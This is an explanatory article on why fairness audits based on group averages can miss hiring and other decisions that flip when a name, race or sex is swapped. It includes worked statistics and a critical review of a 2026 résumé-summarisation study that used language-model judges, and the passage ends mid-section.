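# Why fairness audits based on group averages can miss decisions that change with a person's name, race or sex

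## What a group average measures and what it leaves open

A fairness audit checks whether a system that makes decisions about people treats some groups worse than others. The system may be software that ranks job applicants, a model that scores loan requests, or a human recruiter. The auditor usually sorts people by race, sex or another protected trait, computes an average for each group and compares the averages. The result is a group disparity metric, such as the gap in hiring rates, mean scores or error rates.

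Equal group averages do not show whether a rejected applicant would have succeeded with the same application under another name. A name can help some applicants and hurt just as many others, and the two effects then cancel out in the average.

### The usual metrics

The simplest metrics start from the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. When the groups have equal selection rates, the system satisfies demographic parity. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write this condition as P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1), where Ŷ is the decision and A is the protected trait.

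Groups rarely have exactly equal selection rates in real data, so auditors often report the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a system selects 30 percent of one group and 21 percent of another, the ratio is 0.7. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Vasconcelos and Canedo trace the rule to federal employment guidelines of 1978 in *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models*.

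Unlike selection rates, error-rate metrics take account of whether the decisions were right. Equality of opportunity requires that people who deserve the favourable decision get it equally often in every group. Equalized odds also requires that people who do not deserve it get it equally often in every group. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) reduces equalized odds to a single figure, the larger of the gaps between groups in these two rates.

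These metrics can disagree. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ten people in three groups, where a classifier satisfies demographic parity by accepting exactly half of each group. It is right about everyone in one group, about three quarters of another and only about a quarter of the third. An auditor who looked only at acceptance rates would pass it. Such disagreements are a good reason to report several metrics, but adding more does not help the rejected applicant, because each metric still compares one set of people with another.

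### One résumé under two names

To learn whether a name affects the decision in a particular case, an auditor has to change the name and keep the rest of the case the same. The demographic signal is the part of an input, such as a name or a stated label, that suggests race, sex or another protected trait. A matched set consists of versions of one case that are identical except for that signal. A flip is a difference in the decision between two versions, and the flip rate is the share of compared pairs that flip, whichever version gains.

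A flip is a change in the system's decision, so not every change in its answer counts. Vasconcelos and Canedo test three commercial language models with pairs of prompts that differ in one protected attribute, and a pair fails if the two replies differ too much in meaning or tone. About 79 percent of pairs fail, but this is not a flip rate, because two replies can differ a lot in wording and still recommend the same thing.

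Take 1,000 résumés and suppose that a system reads each of them twice, once under name A and once under name B, where the names suggest different groups. For now, suppose also that the system has no randomness of its own. Every résumé then falls into one of four cells:

| | Selected under B | Rejected under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected under A** | Both names: 200 | A only: 100 |
| **Rejected under A** | B only: 100 | Neither name: 600 |

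Statisticians drew up the same four cells for paired tests of housing agents, as in the National Academies' *Developing a Model of Housing Discrimination*.

The system selects 300 résumés under name A (200 plus 100) and 300 under name B. The 200 résumés that succeed under both names add equally to both totals, so they drop out when one total is subtracted from the other. What remains is

selection gap = (A only − B only) / 1,000 = (100 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.

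This quantity is also the net difference: flips in favour of one group minus flips in favour of the other, as a share of all pairs. The flip rate uses the same two cells with a plus sign:

flip rate = (A only + B only) / 1,000 = (100 + 100) / 1,000 = 20 percent.

So the impact ratio is 1.0, even though one résumé in five would have received a different decision under the other name. This is symmetric instability, in which individual results change but no group gains or loses on average. If the two cells held 130 and 70 instead, the rates would be 33 and 27 percent and the impact ratio about 0.82. The system would still pass the four-fifths rule, and the flip rate would still be 20 percent.

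Comparing error rates does not fix the audit here. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 résumés come from qualified people: 180 of those selected under both names, 60 in each of the two "only" cells and 100 of those rejected under both. Under either name, the system selects 240 of the 400 qualified applicants (60 percent) and 60 of the 600 unqualified ones (10 percent). Equalized odds holds exactly because the decisions that change with the name cancel out within each group, the qualified and the unqualified.

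Real systems can come close to this pattern. Chalehchaleh and colleagues gave six language models 8,243 short statements, nearly all by politicians and other public figures, and asked whether each was true or false. They changed only the speaker's job title, for example from "Assembly Member" to "Assemblyman" or "Assemblywoman". Between the male and female versions, the verdict flipped for 6.5 to 23.6 percent of statements, depending on the model. Flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out, leaving a net difference of at most 2.3 percentage points.

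The least stable model, Llama-3.2 3B, had a flip rate of 23.6 percent and a net difference of 2.2 points, which means it judged roughly 12.9 percent of statements false only when a man made them and 10.7 percent false only when a woman did. GPT-4.1 Mini did best on the group metrics, with a gap of 0.29 points, but it still changed its verdict on about one statement in fifteen.

Some of the flips may come from randomness rather than the job title, so they can't all be attributed to gender. The models ran at their default settings, which normally include some randomness, and Chalehchaleh and colleagues do not report an instability floor, meaning the flip rate between two runs of exactly the same input. Even so, a reader who saw only the small net differences would not have known that any decisions flipped.

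### How many flips two selection rates allow

Many published audits give only selection rates. A few lines of algebra show how much such a report leaves open.

Let p be the selection rate under name A and q the rate under name B. Let s be the share of résumés selected under both names. Then the "A only" share is p − s and the "B only" share is q − s, so that

flip rate = (p − s) + (q − s) = p + q − 2s.

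The two rates fix p and q but not s. All they do is confine it. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It cannot be negative either, and if p and q add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable, at least p + q − 1. These are the Fréchet inequalities, which *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) states in general form:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(p, q).

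Putting the largest possible overlap into the formula gives the fewest flips, and putting in the smallest gives the most:

|p − q| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

Suppose a system screens the same 1,000 résumés under name A and under name B, and selects 30 percent each time. The flip rate, or the share of résumés whose outcome changes with the name, can be anything from 0 to 60 percent. It is 0 if the system selects the same 300 résumés under both names, and 60 percent if it selects two sets of 300 with no résumés in common. An audit that reports only the two selection rates would give the same result in both cases.

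| Rate under A | Rate under B | Impact ratio | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 24% | 0.8 | 6% | 54% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.5 | 1% | 3% |

The range is widest when the system selects about half of the cases and narrows as it selects nearly everyone or nearly no one. The impact ratio of 0.5 in the last row may well deserve alarm, but at such low selection rates very few decisions can have depended on the name. The impact ratio and the flip rate measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

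Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the same problem in experiments on people, such as a test of two versions of a website. If half of the users click under the old version and half under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over one half of the users and lost the other half. Kallus therefore objects to calling a change harmless just because its average effect is zero. He derives limits on the share of people whom a change makes worse off. In the résumé example, these limits are 0 and 30 percent for a switch from name A to name B.

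Kallus also shows that background information can tighten the limits if they are computed separately for each kind of case and then averaged. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 résumés are strong and 500 are weak, and under either name the system selects 60 percent of the strong ones and none of the weak ones. The overall selection rate is still 30 percent under each name. But the decision can't change with the name for any of the weak résumés, and it can change for at most 80 percent of the strong ones, so the upper limit falls from 60 percent of all résumés to 40 percent.

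Breaking an average down by group can also raise the minimum share of decisions that must change with the name. Suppose instead that half of the résumés are for engineering jobs, where the system selects 40 percent under name A and 20 percent under name B, and half are for nursing jobs, where the rates are reversed. Overall, the system selects 30 percent under each name. But the gap within each occupation is 20 points, so the decision must change with the name for at least 20 percent of all résumés. A breakdown by occupation would reveal this cancellation without any matched sets. It would not reveal cancellation among the engineering résumés themselves, and an auditor cannot know in advance which breakdown to try.

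Kallus proves that, outside degenerate cases, no amount of ordinary experimental data can determine the share exactly, because nobody sees the same person under both treatments. An auditor of a software system has an advantage over a medical researcher here. The auditor can run the same résumé through the software twice without the first run affecting the second, and so can fill in all four cells directly. This is much harder with a human recruiter, who may notice two résumés that differ only in the name.

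### Zero on average, or zero for everyone

Statisticians have long distinguished two meanings of the claim that a treatment "has no effect". *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) compares them. Jerzy Neyman's null hypothesis is that the average effect is zero, while Ronald Fisher's, known as the sharp null, is that the effect is zero for every unit.

For the résumé audit, write Yᵢ(A) = 1 if the system selects résumé i under name A and 0 if it does not, and define Yᵢ(B) likewise. The effect of the name on résumé i is τᵢ = Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B), which is 1, 0 or −1. The two hypotheses are

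- Neyman's null: the mean of τᵢ over all résumés is 0;
- Fisher's sharp null: τᵢ = 0 for every résumé i.

If every τᵢ is zero, their mean is also zero, so the sharp null implies Neyman's null, but the reverse does not hold. In the table of four cells, τᵢ is 1 for 100 résumés, −1 for another 100 and 0 for the remaining 800. The mean is zero, so Neyman's null is true, but the sharp null is false because the name changes the decision for 200 résumés. The two hypotheses coincide only if the name has the same effect on every résumé, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a system that reads names in context.

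A comparison of selection rates tests Neyman's null, which is that the average effect is zero. An employer who wants to know whether one group loses out overall should run this test. But it is a mistake to report the result as evidence for the sharp null, which is that no individual decision would change, for instance by writing that the system "does not take names into account".

Fisher's test can also miss individual effects, depending on the test statistic. The version that Ding examines uses the difference between the two group averages, and it can be less sensitive than Neyman's test. In one of his simulations, with 100 units split 70 to 30, Neyman's test rejected its hypothesis in 70 of 1,000 repetitions. Fisher's test rejected in only 8, although the sharp null was false throughout. An auditor who tests the sharp null with the selection gap is still relying on a quantity in which the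 effects cancel, and needs a statistic that uses the pairs instead.

If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, a single flip refutes the sharp null. Most language models in normal use can give different answers to the same input, so for them it is more sensible to define the sharp null in terms of probabilities. The case-level effect is the change in one case's probability of a favourable decision when the demographic signal changes. The sharp null is then the hypothesis that this effect is zero for every case, which a single flip can't disprove.

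### Scores instead of decisions

The same cancellation occurs in the many systems that produce a score. If name A raises the scores of 500 résumés by four points and lowers the scores of the other 500 by four, the mean score is the same under both names, even though every résumé's score is different.

Speicher and colleagues offer a more general way to see how little of the picture a comparison of group means may cover. They borrow a measure of income inequality from economics and apply it to the benefit that each person gets from a system. In their main application a person receives a benefit of 2 for an undeserved favourable decision, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrongful rejection. For n people with benefits bᵢ and mean benefit μ, the index is

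E = (1/2n) Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

The generalized entropy index is zero when everyone gets the same benefit. It is useful because it splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if each person received their group's mean benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. Speicher and colleagues point out that the usual group metrics correspond only to the between-group part.

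In their ten-person example, the total index is 0.2. The three group means are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, and replacing each person's benefit with their group's mean gives a between-group part of 0.025. The other 0.175, seven eighths of the total, comes from differences within groups.

The imbalance was even larger on real data. Speicher and colleagues trained standard classifiers on the records of 5,786 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data set, published by the news organisation ProPublica, and grouped the defendants by race and sex. They then varied the cutoff, the score at or above which a case gets the favourable decision. For one of the classifiers, a logistic regression, the total index peaked at close to 0.6, while the between-group part never rose above 0.01. They suggest this is partly because there are far fewer groups than people. Dividing people into smaller groups raises the between-group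 share, which would reach 100% if each person were a separate group.

They also found that trying to reduce only the inequality between groups can increase inequality within a group. When they trained the classifier to even out false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, inequality among the white defendants rose almost steadily as they tightened the constraint. Total inequality also rose over part of the range.

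More recent evidence comes from recommender systems, which suggest films, music or jobs to users. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) used four language models as recommenders, measured how good the suggestions were for each user, and applied the same inequality measures to groups and to individuals. For music, with users grouped by sex, age and region, the best-performing model had an Atkinson index (another measure of income inequality, where 0 is perfect equality) of 0.002 between groups and about 0.36 between individuals. For films, the figures were 0.015 and 0.636. Job suggestions were poor for nearly everybody, and their quality was unequal between groups (0.547) as well as between individuals (0.948).

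Rampisela and colleagues found no measure of individual fairness that consistently ranked the models in the same order as any measure of group fairness, so it seems that neither kind can substitute for the other when choosing between models.

Both studies support the claim that fairness between groups is weak evidence of how evenly a system treats individuals. They do not show that names or other demographic signals cause the unevenness. Some people's taste in music is harder to predict than others', and some defendants' records are more misleading. Measures of within-group inequality do not separate these differences from any effect of demographic signals.

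The within-group part cannot detect flips, which are visible only in the matched pairs. In the example of 1,000 résumés with both selection rates at 30 percent, counting selection as a benefit of 1 and rejection as 0 gives a between-group part of zero and a within-group part of about 1.17. Both values are the same whether no résumés flip or 600 do, because the index depends on how many résumés succeed under each name, not on which ones.

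### Fairness towards an individual

Name-swap audits draw on two definitions researchers have proposed for what it means to treat an individual fairly.

The older one is individual fairness, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar treatment. A measure d(x, y) specifies how different two people are for the task, and the system's probabilities of each outcome for x and y may differ by no more than d(x, y). Dwork and colleagues argue that equal selection rates are not enough. For example, a firm could meet its quota by deliberately picking unqualified members of a group, so as to build a case against that group later. The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to choose and defend d. A matched set avoids most of that difficulty. If the name is irrelevant to the job, the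 two versions of a résumé are at distance zero, and the system must give them the same chance of success.

Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person have the same probability in the actual world as in a world where that person had belonged to a different group. Changing someone's race or sex also changes whatever that trait has caused in their life, and working out those effects requires a causal model of how the trait influences schooling, income, employment and so on. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who probably would not have had the same income if he had been a woman.

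Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the schools, employers and dates unchanged. It tests whether the system's output stays the same when only the name changes, which is a narrower property than counterfactual fairness.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that it usually makes sense to imagine a person with a different race and everything else unchanged. Doing so treats race as a detachable feature, which many accounts of race reject. It also requires deciding which imagined worlds are close enough to the real one, and different choices can lead to contradictory verdicts about the same decision. The narrower test of replacing one name with another avoids these problems in making the change, because both documents exist and anyone can compare the outputs. The problems arise only when the auditor interprets what the result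 means for actual applicants.

A system can pass the name swap and still be unfair in the wider sense. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer sets its prices by colour and doesn't use race, an auditor who changes only the race on the application form will find a flip rate of zero, but members of that group will still, on average, pay more than their driving warrants.

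## A résumé experiment with equal group scores and unstable individual scores

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested the name swap on a two-step hiring process. One language model reads a résumé and writes a short summary, and a second model scores the applicant from that summary. Average scores were almost the same for every group of names. But when the second model read only the summary's closing assessment, the same application received different scores under different names in roughly half of cases. This is symmetric instability, though it is harder to tell how much of it the names caused.

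### Eight names on one résumé

The researchers wanted realistic résumés without the incidental differences found between real people's résumés. They started with OpenResume, a set of synthetic career histories modelled on anonymised real ones, and added task descriptions from O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database of occupations. They gave every job four tasks (one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social) and every applicant a bachelor's degree. This produced 1,073 résumés covering 232 job titles. Most have five versions with different tasks, for a total of 5,118 documents. The researchers matched each document with three real job advertisements.

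Each document then appeared under eight names, one for each combination of sex and racial or ethnic group (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). The first names came from a pool of 320, and each group had a single surname (Schwartz, Washington, Vazquez or Yang). The eight versions form a matched set, such as a software developer's résumé headed "Carson Schwartz" and seven copies that differ only in the name.

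Four models generated the summaries: GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI and the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each model ran twice on every input, with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) each time. This produced 5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries. The researchers dropped incomplete sets and summaries of the wrong length, which left 928,568.

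The models ran at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always picks the word to which it assigns the highest probability. Two runs can still differ, because the software and hardware don't always do the arithmetic in exactly the same way. Comparing the second run with the first shows how much they differ.

Every summary had to state facts from the résumé in three sentences, then explain in a fourth how the applicant's experience fits the job. The models were instructed not to mention the name and to write "the applicant" and "they". Of the summaries, 99.6 percent left out the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. A reader of the summary therefore cannot normally see the name, so the name can affect that reader's judgement only by changing what the first model wrote.

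### What changed in the wording

On average, the summaries differed very little between groups. The models' summaries had mean lengths of 85 to 119 tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest gap between any two groups was 0.71 tokens. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed between groups by about 0.01 at most. Some of these gaps are statistically significant because there are so many summaries, but they are too small for a recruiter to notice.

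The three factual sentences also described a similar mix of tasks for every group, with no category's share differing by more than about 1.5 percentage points between groups. Nghiem and colleagues also used an automated fact-checker to estimate the probability that the résumé supports each sentence. For GPT-4o-mini's third sentence, the highest and lowest estimates in a matched set differed by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.09 for Gemma's. Each matched set contains eight separately written sentences, so some difference would appear even if all eight were written for the same name.

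The researchers examined the fourth sentence most closely. They used a word list to score its subjectivity and a trained classifier to score its agency, which is how far it presents someone as taking the initiative. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

In one of their examples, Llama summarised an application for a chief executive's post. Under an Asian woman's name, the summary's fourth sentence mentions the ability to "direct staff, collaborate with the board, and communicate effectively with stakeholders", and its agency score is 0.08. Under a Black man's name, the sentence lists "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", and the score is 0.90. Many readers would find the two about equally flattering, so some of this gap probably comes from the classifier's sensitivity to small changes in phrasing. The gap can also go the other way. In an example from GPT-4o-mini,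 for a scientist's post, the Asian woman's sentence scores 0.97 and the Black man's 0.06.

Gaps like these could also arise between two runs under one name. To compare the two sources of variation, Nghiem and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They took pairs of summaries with the same name and different seeds, and computed the absolute difference in agency for each pair.
2. They set a tail threshold at the 95th percentile of these differences, so that only about 5 percent of same-name pairs exceed it.
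3. They took pairs with the same seed and different names, and counted how many exceed the same threshold.

The across-name to within-name ratio is the share of different-name pairs that differ by more than the threshold, divided by the same share for same-name pairs. At a ratio of 1, changing the name produces large differences no more often than rerunning the same input.

For Gemma the threshold is 0.169. Between Asian men's and White women's names, 4.6 percent of pairs differ by more than this in one direction and 5.0 percent in the other, or nearly 10 percent in total. The ratio is 1.93. Yet the mean difference in agency between the two groups is only 0.001, because the large differences cancel out.

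| Model | Tail threshold for agency | Highest ratio for any two groups | Mean difference, same name | Mean difference, those two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.169 | 1.93 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Llama | 0.227 | 1.76 | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| Qwen | 0.282 | 1.51 | 0.054 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.327 | 1.06 | 0.079 | 0.081 |

(The mean differences in the table ignore direction, so they do not cancel.)

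GPT-4o-mini has the best ratio, but its fourth sentences vary the most. Its ratio is close to 1 because rerunning the same input changes the sentence about as much as changing the name does. An applicant's summary varies more with GPT-4o-mini than with Gemma, although little of that variation comes from the name.

The result does not seem to depend on the choice of the 95th percentile. For the three open models, the ratios stay level or rise as the threshold moves from the 90th to the 99th percentile. For Gemma's subjectivity scores, however, a difference counted as "large" can be quite small, because nearly 95 percent of same-name pairs have identical subjectivity, which puts the threshold at only 0.042.

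### From summaries to hiring decisions

Nghiem and colleagues then simulated a hiring decision. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, which the study calls judges, acted as hiring managers and scored each applicant's competence, agency and overall fit from 1 to 10. In three separate conditions, they read the original résumé with the name on it, only the fourth sentence of the summary, or the full summary. Each condition covered 5,000 matched sets, or 40,000 texts. The main results use summaries by Gemma, whose fourth sentences showed the largest name effect relative to noise.

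An applicant passes if the fit score reaches the cutoff. Suppose that k of the eight versions in a set pass. Each of these k versions forms a flip with each of the 8 − k versions that fail, and eight versions make 28 pairs, so

flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28.

If one of the eight versions passes, the flip rate is 1 × 7 / 28 = 25 percent. If four pass, it is 4 × 4 / 28, or about 57 percent, the highest possible value. If all eight pass or all eight fail, it is zero. The published figure is the average over all sets.

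Any set with a flip in it has a rate between 25 and 57 percent, so a low average can still involve many applications. The highest average in the results below, 10.2 percent, means that between 18 and 41 percent of applications passed under some names and failed under others.

These are the results at a cutoff of 6. The score range is the highest fit score in a set minus the lowest. The last column gives H, the statistic from a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the fit scores together and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher. With eight groups, H must exceed about 14.1 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

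| Judge | Text | Flip rate | Mean score range | Sets with a range of 2 or more | H for group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.6% | 0.53 | 5.4% | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 8.8% | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 4.4% | 0.47 | 5.9% | 1.5 |
| Gemma | Résumé | 2.9% | 0.35 | 8.1% | 19.1 |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 10.2% | 0.71 | 20.6% | 16.5 |
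| Gemma | Full summary | 4.4% | 0.42 | 8.3% | 0.9 |

When given the résumé, the GPT-4o-mini judge gave Black and Hispanic women the highest average fit score (5.66) and White men the lowest (5.50). When given only the fourth sentence, its group averages were all between 6.28 and 6.32. The gap between groups shrank by about three quarters, but the flip rate rose by more than half. An auditor who compared only the group averages would have concluded that the summaries made the process fairer.

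The remaining variation did not consistently favour any group. Nghiem and colleagues checked which names the GPT-4o-mini judge scored highest and lowest in the sets whose fourth sentences varied most in agency. No group's names received the highest or lowest score more often than expected by chance.

Larger differences in wording went with larger differences in score. In a regression on pairs of names, a difference of 1 in agency predicts an extra 1.4 points of disagreement about fit for the GPT-4o-mini judge and 2.4 points for the Gemma judge. For the agency gap in the chief executive example, the predicted increase is about 1.2 and 2.0 points. But agency and subjectivity together explain only 9 percent of the variation in disagreement for one judge and 17 percent for the other, so most of it must come from other features of the wording or from randomness in the judges' scoring.

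The fourth sentence may also affect how a judge rates the rest of the summary, which Nghiem and colleagues call anchoring. They selected the 10 percent of sets in which the fourth sentence's agency varied most. When the GPT-4o-mini judge scored full summaries, 15.2 percent of these sets had a score range of 2 or more, compared with 5.1 percent of the others. When it scored the résumés for the same applications, the figures were much closer, at 7.2 and 5.3 percent.

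The evidence for anchoring is weaker than these figures suggest. When GPT-4o-mini writes the summaries instead of Gemma, the full-summary figures are 7.8 and 6.1 percent, so the effect nearly disappears. Also, when a model's fourth sentence varies a lot, its first three may vary as well. A cleaner test would keep the first three sentences fixed and swap only the fourth.

### How well the claims hold up

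Nghiem and colleagues write that judging the fourth sentence alone roughly doubles the score range and triples the rate of large disagreements. The range doubles with the Gemma judge but is only 1.4 times as wide with the GPT-4o-mini judge. Large disagreements become about two and a half times as common with both judges.

They also place the full summary between the other two conditions, which is right for the Gemma judge. But for the GPT-4o-mini judge, full summaries produced fewer flips than résumés (4.4 against 5.6 percent) and a smaller score range, so summarising a résumé does not necessarily make the decision less stable. The clear increase in instability appears when a judge is given only one sentence of opinion, and employers are unlikely to use a summary that way.

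The results of the group tests are more mixed than the study's text suggests. It reports that, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, none of the tests on the fourth sentence came close to significance. That is true for the summaries GPT-4o-mini wrote, but for Gemma's summaries, which the main results use, the tests for competence and agency are both significant. With Gemma as the judge, all three tests are significant. The effects are tiny, though. The group accounts for at most 0.03 percent of the variation in scores, and no more than 0.14 percent even in the résumé condition, where the study finds directional bias.

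A Kruskal-Wallis test is also a poor choice for matched data. It treats the 40,000 scores as unrelated, although each application received eight of them. The large differences between strong and weak applications then count as noise and can hide a small difference between names. If the scores were unrelated and the names had no effect, H would average about 7. In the full-summary condition, all twelve values of H (two summarising models, two judges, three scores) lie between 0.6 and 1.9, which is a sign of this noise. A paired test such as Friedman's, which ranks the eight names within each application, would be more sensitive.

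A better test would probably not overturn the main finding about groups. For the GPT-4o-mini judge, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages in the fourth-sentence condition is 0.04 points on a ten-point scale. A paired test might well find this gap significant, but it would still be small. The résumé and fourth-sentence conditions differ in the amount of directional bias, and it would be wrong to call only one of them biased.

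### Names or noise

A more serious gap in the simulation is that Nghiem and colleagues ran a same-name baseline for the wording of the summaries but not for the judges' scores, so the flip rates can't be compared with how often scores flip when the name stays the same. Some flips would occur if a judge scored the same sentence twice, and more would occur if the first model summarised the same résumé twice under the same name. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, included a baseline for decisions by running 500 patient descriptions through the same model twice with identical settings.

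The comparison between conditions is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the résumé condition, a judge reads eight texts that are identical except for the name. In the fourth-sentence condition, it reads eight sentences that another model wrote separately, so they vary partly by chance. That variation would probably cause more disagreement even if names had no effect.

GPT-4o-mini's summaries suggest that chance variation in wording plays a large part in the unstable scores. Their across-name to within-name ratio is close to 1, so changing the name adds almost nothing to the ordinary variation between runs. Yet when the GPT-4o-mini judge read only the fourth sentence, their mean score range was 0.80, slightly more than the 0.74 for Gemma's summaries. Sets with a range of 2 or more were about equally common (13.7 and 14.0 percent).

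The study's analysis of overlap supports the same conclusion. Nghiem and colleagues looked at the sets in which at least one pair of different names exceeded the tail threshold. Depending on the model and measure, 72 to 88 percent of these sets also had at least one pair with the same name and different seeds that exceeded it. Among all sets, only 18 to 21 percent had such a same-name pair.

Part of this overlap arises automatically, because one odd sentence among the sixteen in a set (eight names with two seeds each) widens both kinds of difference. But noise would also produce this pattern. If names had a stable effect, there would be much less overlap, because the two runs under one name would agree with each other and differ from the two runs under another.

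For the three open models, variation between runs does not explain all the differences, since changing the name produces large differences up to 1.9 times as often as changing the seed. The excess may still not be due to race or sex. Unlike a new seed at temperature zero, a new name changes the input, and a language model may react to almost any change in its input. Separating the two explanations requires a placebo swap, which replaces the name with another from the same group.

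The closest the study comes to a placebo swap is comparing types of name pairs. Pairs that suggest the same race but different sexes produce large differences somewhat less often than pairs that differ in both. But same-race pairs in this experiment also share a surname, so less of the text changes.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) did run placebo swaps in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, using models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. When they replaced a name with one that suggested another race or sex, an average of 46 percent of the résumés in the top five dropped out. Replacing it with an equally common name from the same group had a very similar effect. For one model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73 percent of the top five. Ranking by similarity is a different task from writing a summary, so these results don't settle how to interpret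 Nghiem and colleagues' findings, but they are a good reason not to attribute every effect of changing a name to race or sex.

Seshadri and colleagues also used paired tests to check whether résumé summaries differed on average by sex or race in measures such as reading ease and positivity. They found almost no differences by sex. For race, about 17 percent of the tests were significant for the least consistent model. These tests would not have detected changes in individual summaries that cancelled out on average.

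Nghiem and colleagues describe their flip rates as conservative lower bounds on real-world bias, because their synthetic résumés lack the differences in writing style that go with race or sex in real ones. That would hold if names caused all the flips, but the rates include an unknown amount of noise, so the effect of the names could be smaller than the rates suggest. They also present the flip rates alongside the 50 percent gap in callbacks from an earlier field experiment with human employers, which is not comparable because it is a difference between group averages.

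### Which applications are fragile

Some applications are much more likely than others to show large differences between names. Nghiem and colleagues tried to predict which ones would, using eight regressions, one for each combination of the four models and the two measures of wording. Each additional standard deviation in the number of jobs on the résumé raised the odds of a large difference by 17 to 58 percent. A closer match between the applicant's latest job and the advertised one lowered the odds in six of the eight regressions, and a longer résumé lowered them in seven. Each of these three effects was significant in five of the eight. The lengths of the advertisement and the name made no difference.

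Instability was also greatest in occupations that call for leadership, decision-making or dealing with people, plausibly because the model has more freedom in these cases. If an applicant has held six jobs and suits the post only moderately well, the model can describe the fit in one sentence in many ways, and a small disturbance can change which sentence it writes.

### Older models and no human recruiters

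All four models date from 2024, and by late 2026 they were small or outdated. Newer ones may be steadier. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests models on 3,000 short decision scenarios, swapping names, credentials and other details that it treats as irrelevant. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, changed 1.1 percent of its decisions. In those scenarios, models make a direct choice, such as whether to interview someone, so the result doesn't show how a newer model would behave when one model scores what another has written.

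No human recruiter took part in the experiment either. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful human evaluation would need hiring professionals. A recruiter might overlook the difference between an applicant who can "direct staff" and one with experience of "staff management", or might give the three factual sentences more weight than the model judges did.

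## Building cases that differ only in the demographic signal

A flipped decision is evidence about race or sex only if the two versions of a case differ in nothing else that could affect the decision. This is hard because a new name can also suggest a different age or social class, and even an irrelevant change of wording can alter a language model's answer. The auditor has to choose the decision, the cases, the signal and the names with this in mind, and then add control swaps.

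### The decision and the cases

An audit should test the decision the system makes in real use, with the same settings. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran two copies of the model Gemma 3 12B on the same 50 patient cases, a compressed copy on their own computer and a higher-precision copy through a commercial service. When the cases stated race and sex, the higher-precision copy recommended the high opioid dose 25 percentage points more often. The software and prompt format also differed, so the compression may not be the cause, but an audit of one copy would be a poor guide to the other.

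The trait must be irrelevant to the right answer in every case, or a decision that changes with the trait may be good judgement. *EQUITRIAGE* started with 9,368 descriptions of emergency patients and excluded 22 from its comparisons because the complaint was linked to the patient's sex.

The cases must also leave the decision open. In a pilot, Young and Matthews asked four models to assess the pain of patients whose descriptions included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10. The models repeated that rating in 61 to 100 percent of responses, so race and sex could hardly affect the assessment, and the researchers removed the ratings before the main experiments. A similar problem arises when a model offers treatment in nearly every case. On the 50 cases, 9 of 17 model configurations offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95 percent of the time.

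If the other details in a case already settle the decision, changing the name, race or sex will rarely flip it, so a low flip rate on such cases is weak evidence of fairness. Selection rates near 0 or 100 percent and outputs that copy a number from the input are signs of this problem. Testing only borderline cases can overstate the flip rate, since they probably flip more often than ordinary ones.

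Running a few cases many times does not replace having more cases. Young and Matthews began with six cases. Their case-level test randomly reverses the signs of the cases' differences and compares the observed result with the results of these reversals. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. They compared seven groups with White men, and a p-value of that size cannot remain significant after a correction for seven comparisons.

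### Name, label, pronoun or indirect cue

An explicit label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", states the demographic clearly, and changing it alters only a word or two. But applicants rarely state their race on a résumé, and a model may have learned to answer carefully when it sees such a label. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* found that test sentences with explicit labels can distort the measurement. In tests with these sentences, models consistently appeared to classify text associated with White people as negative at disproportionately high rates.

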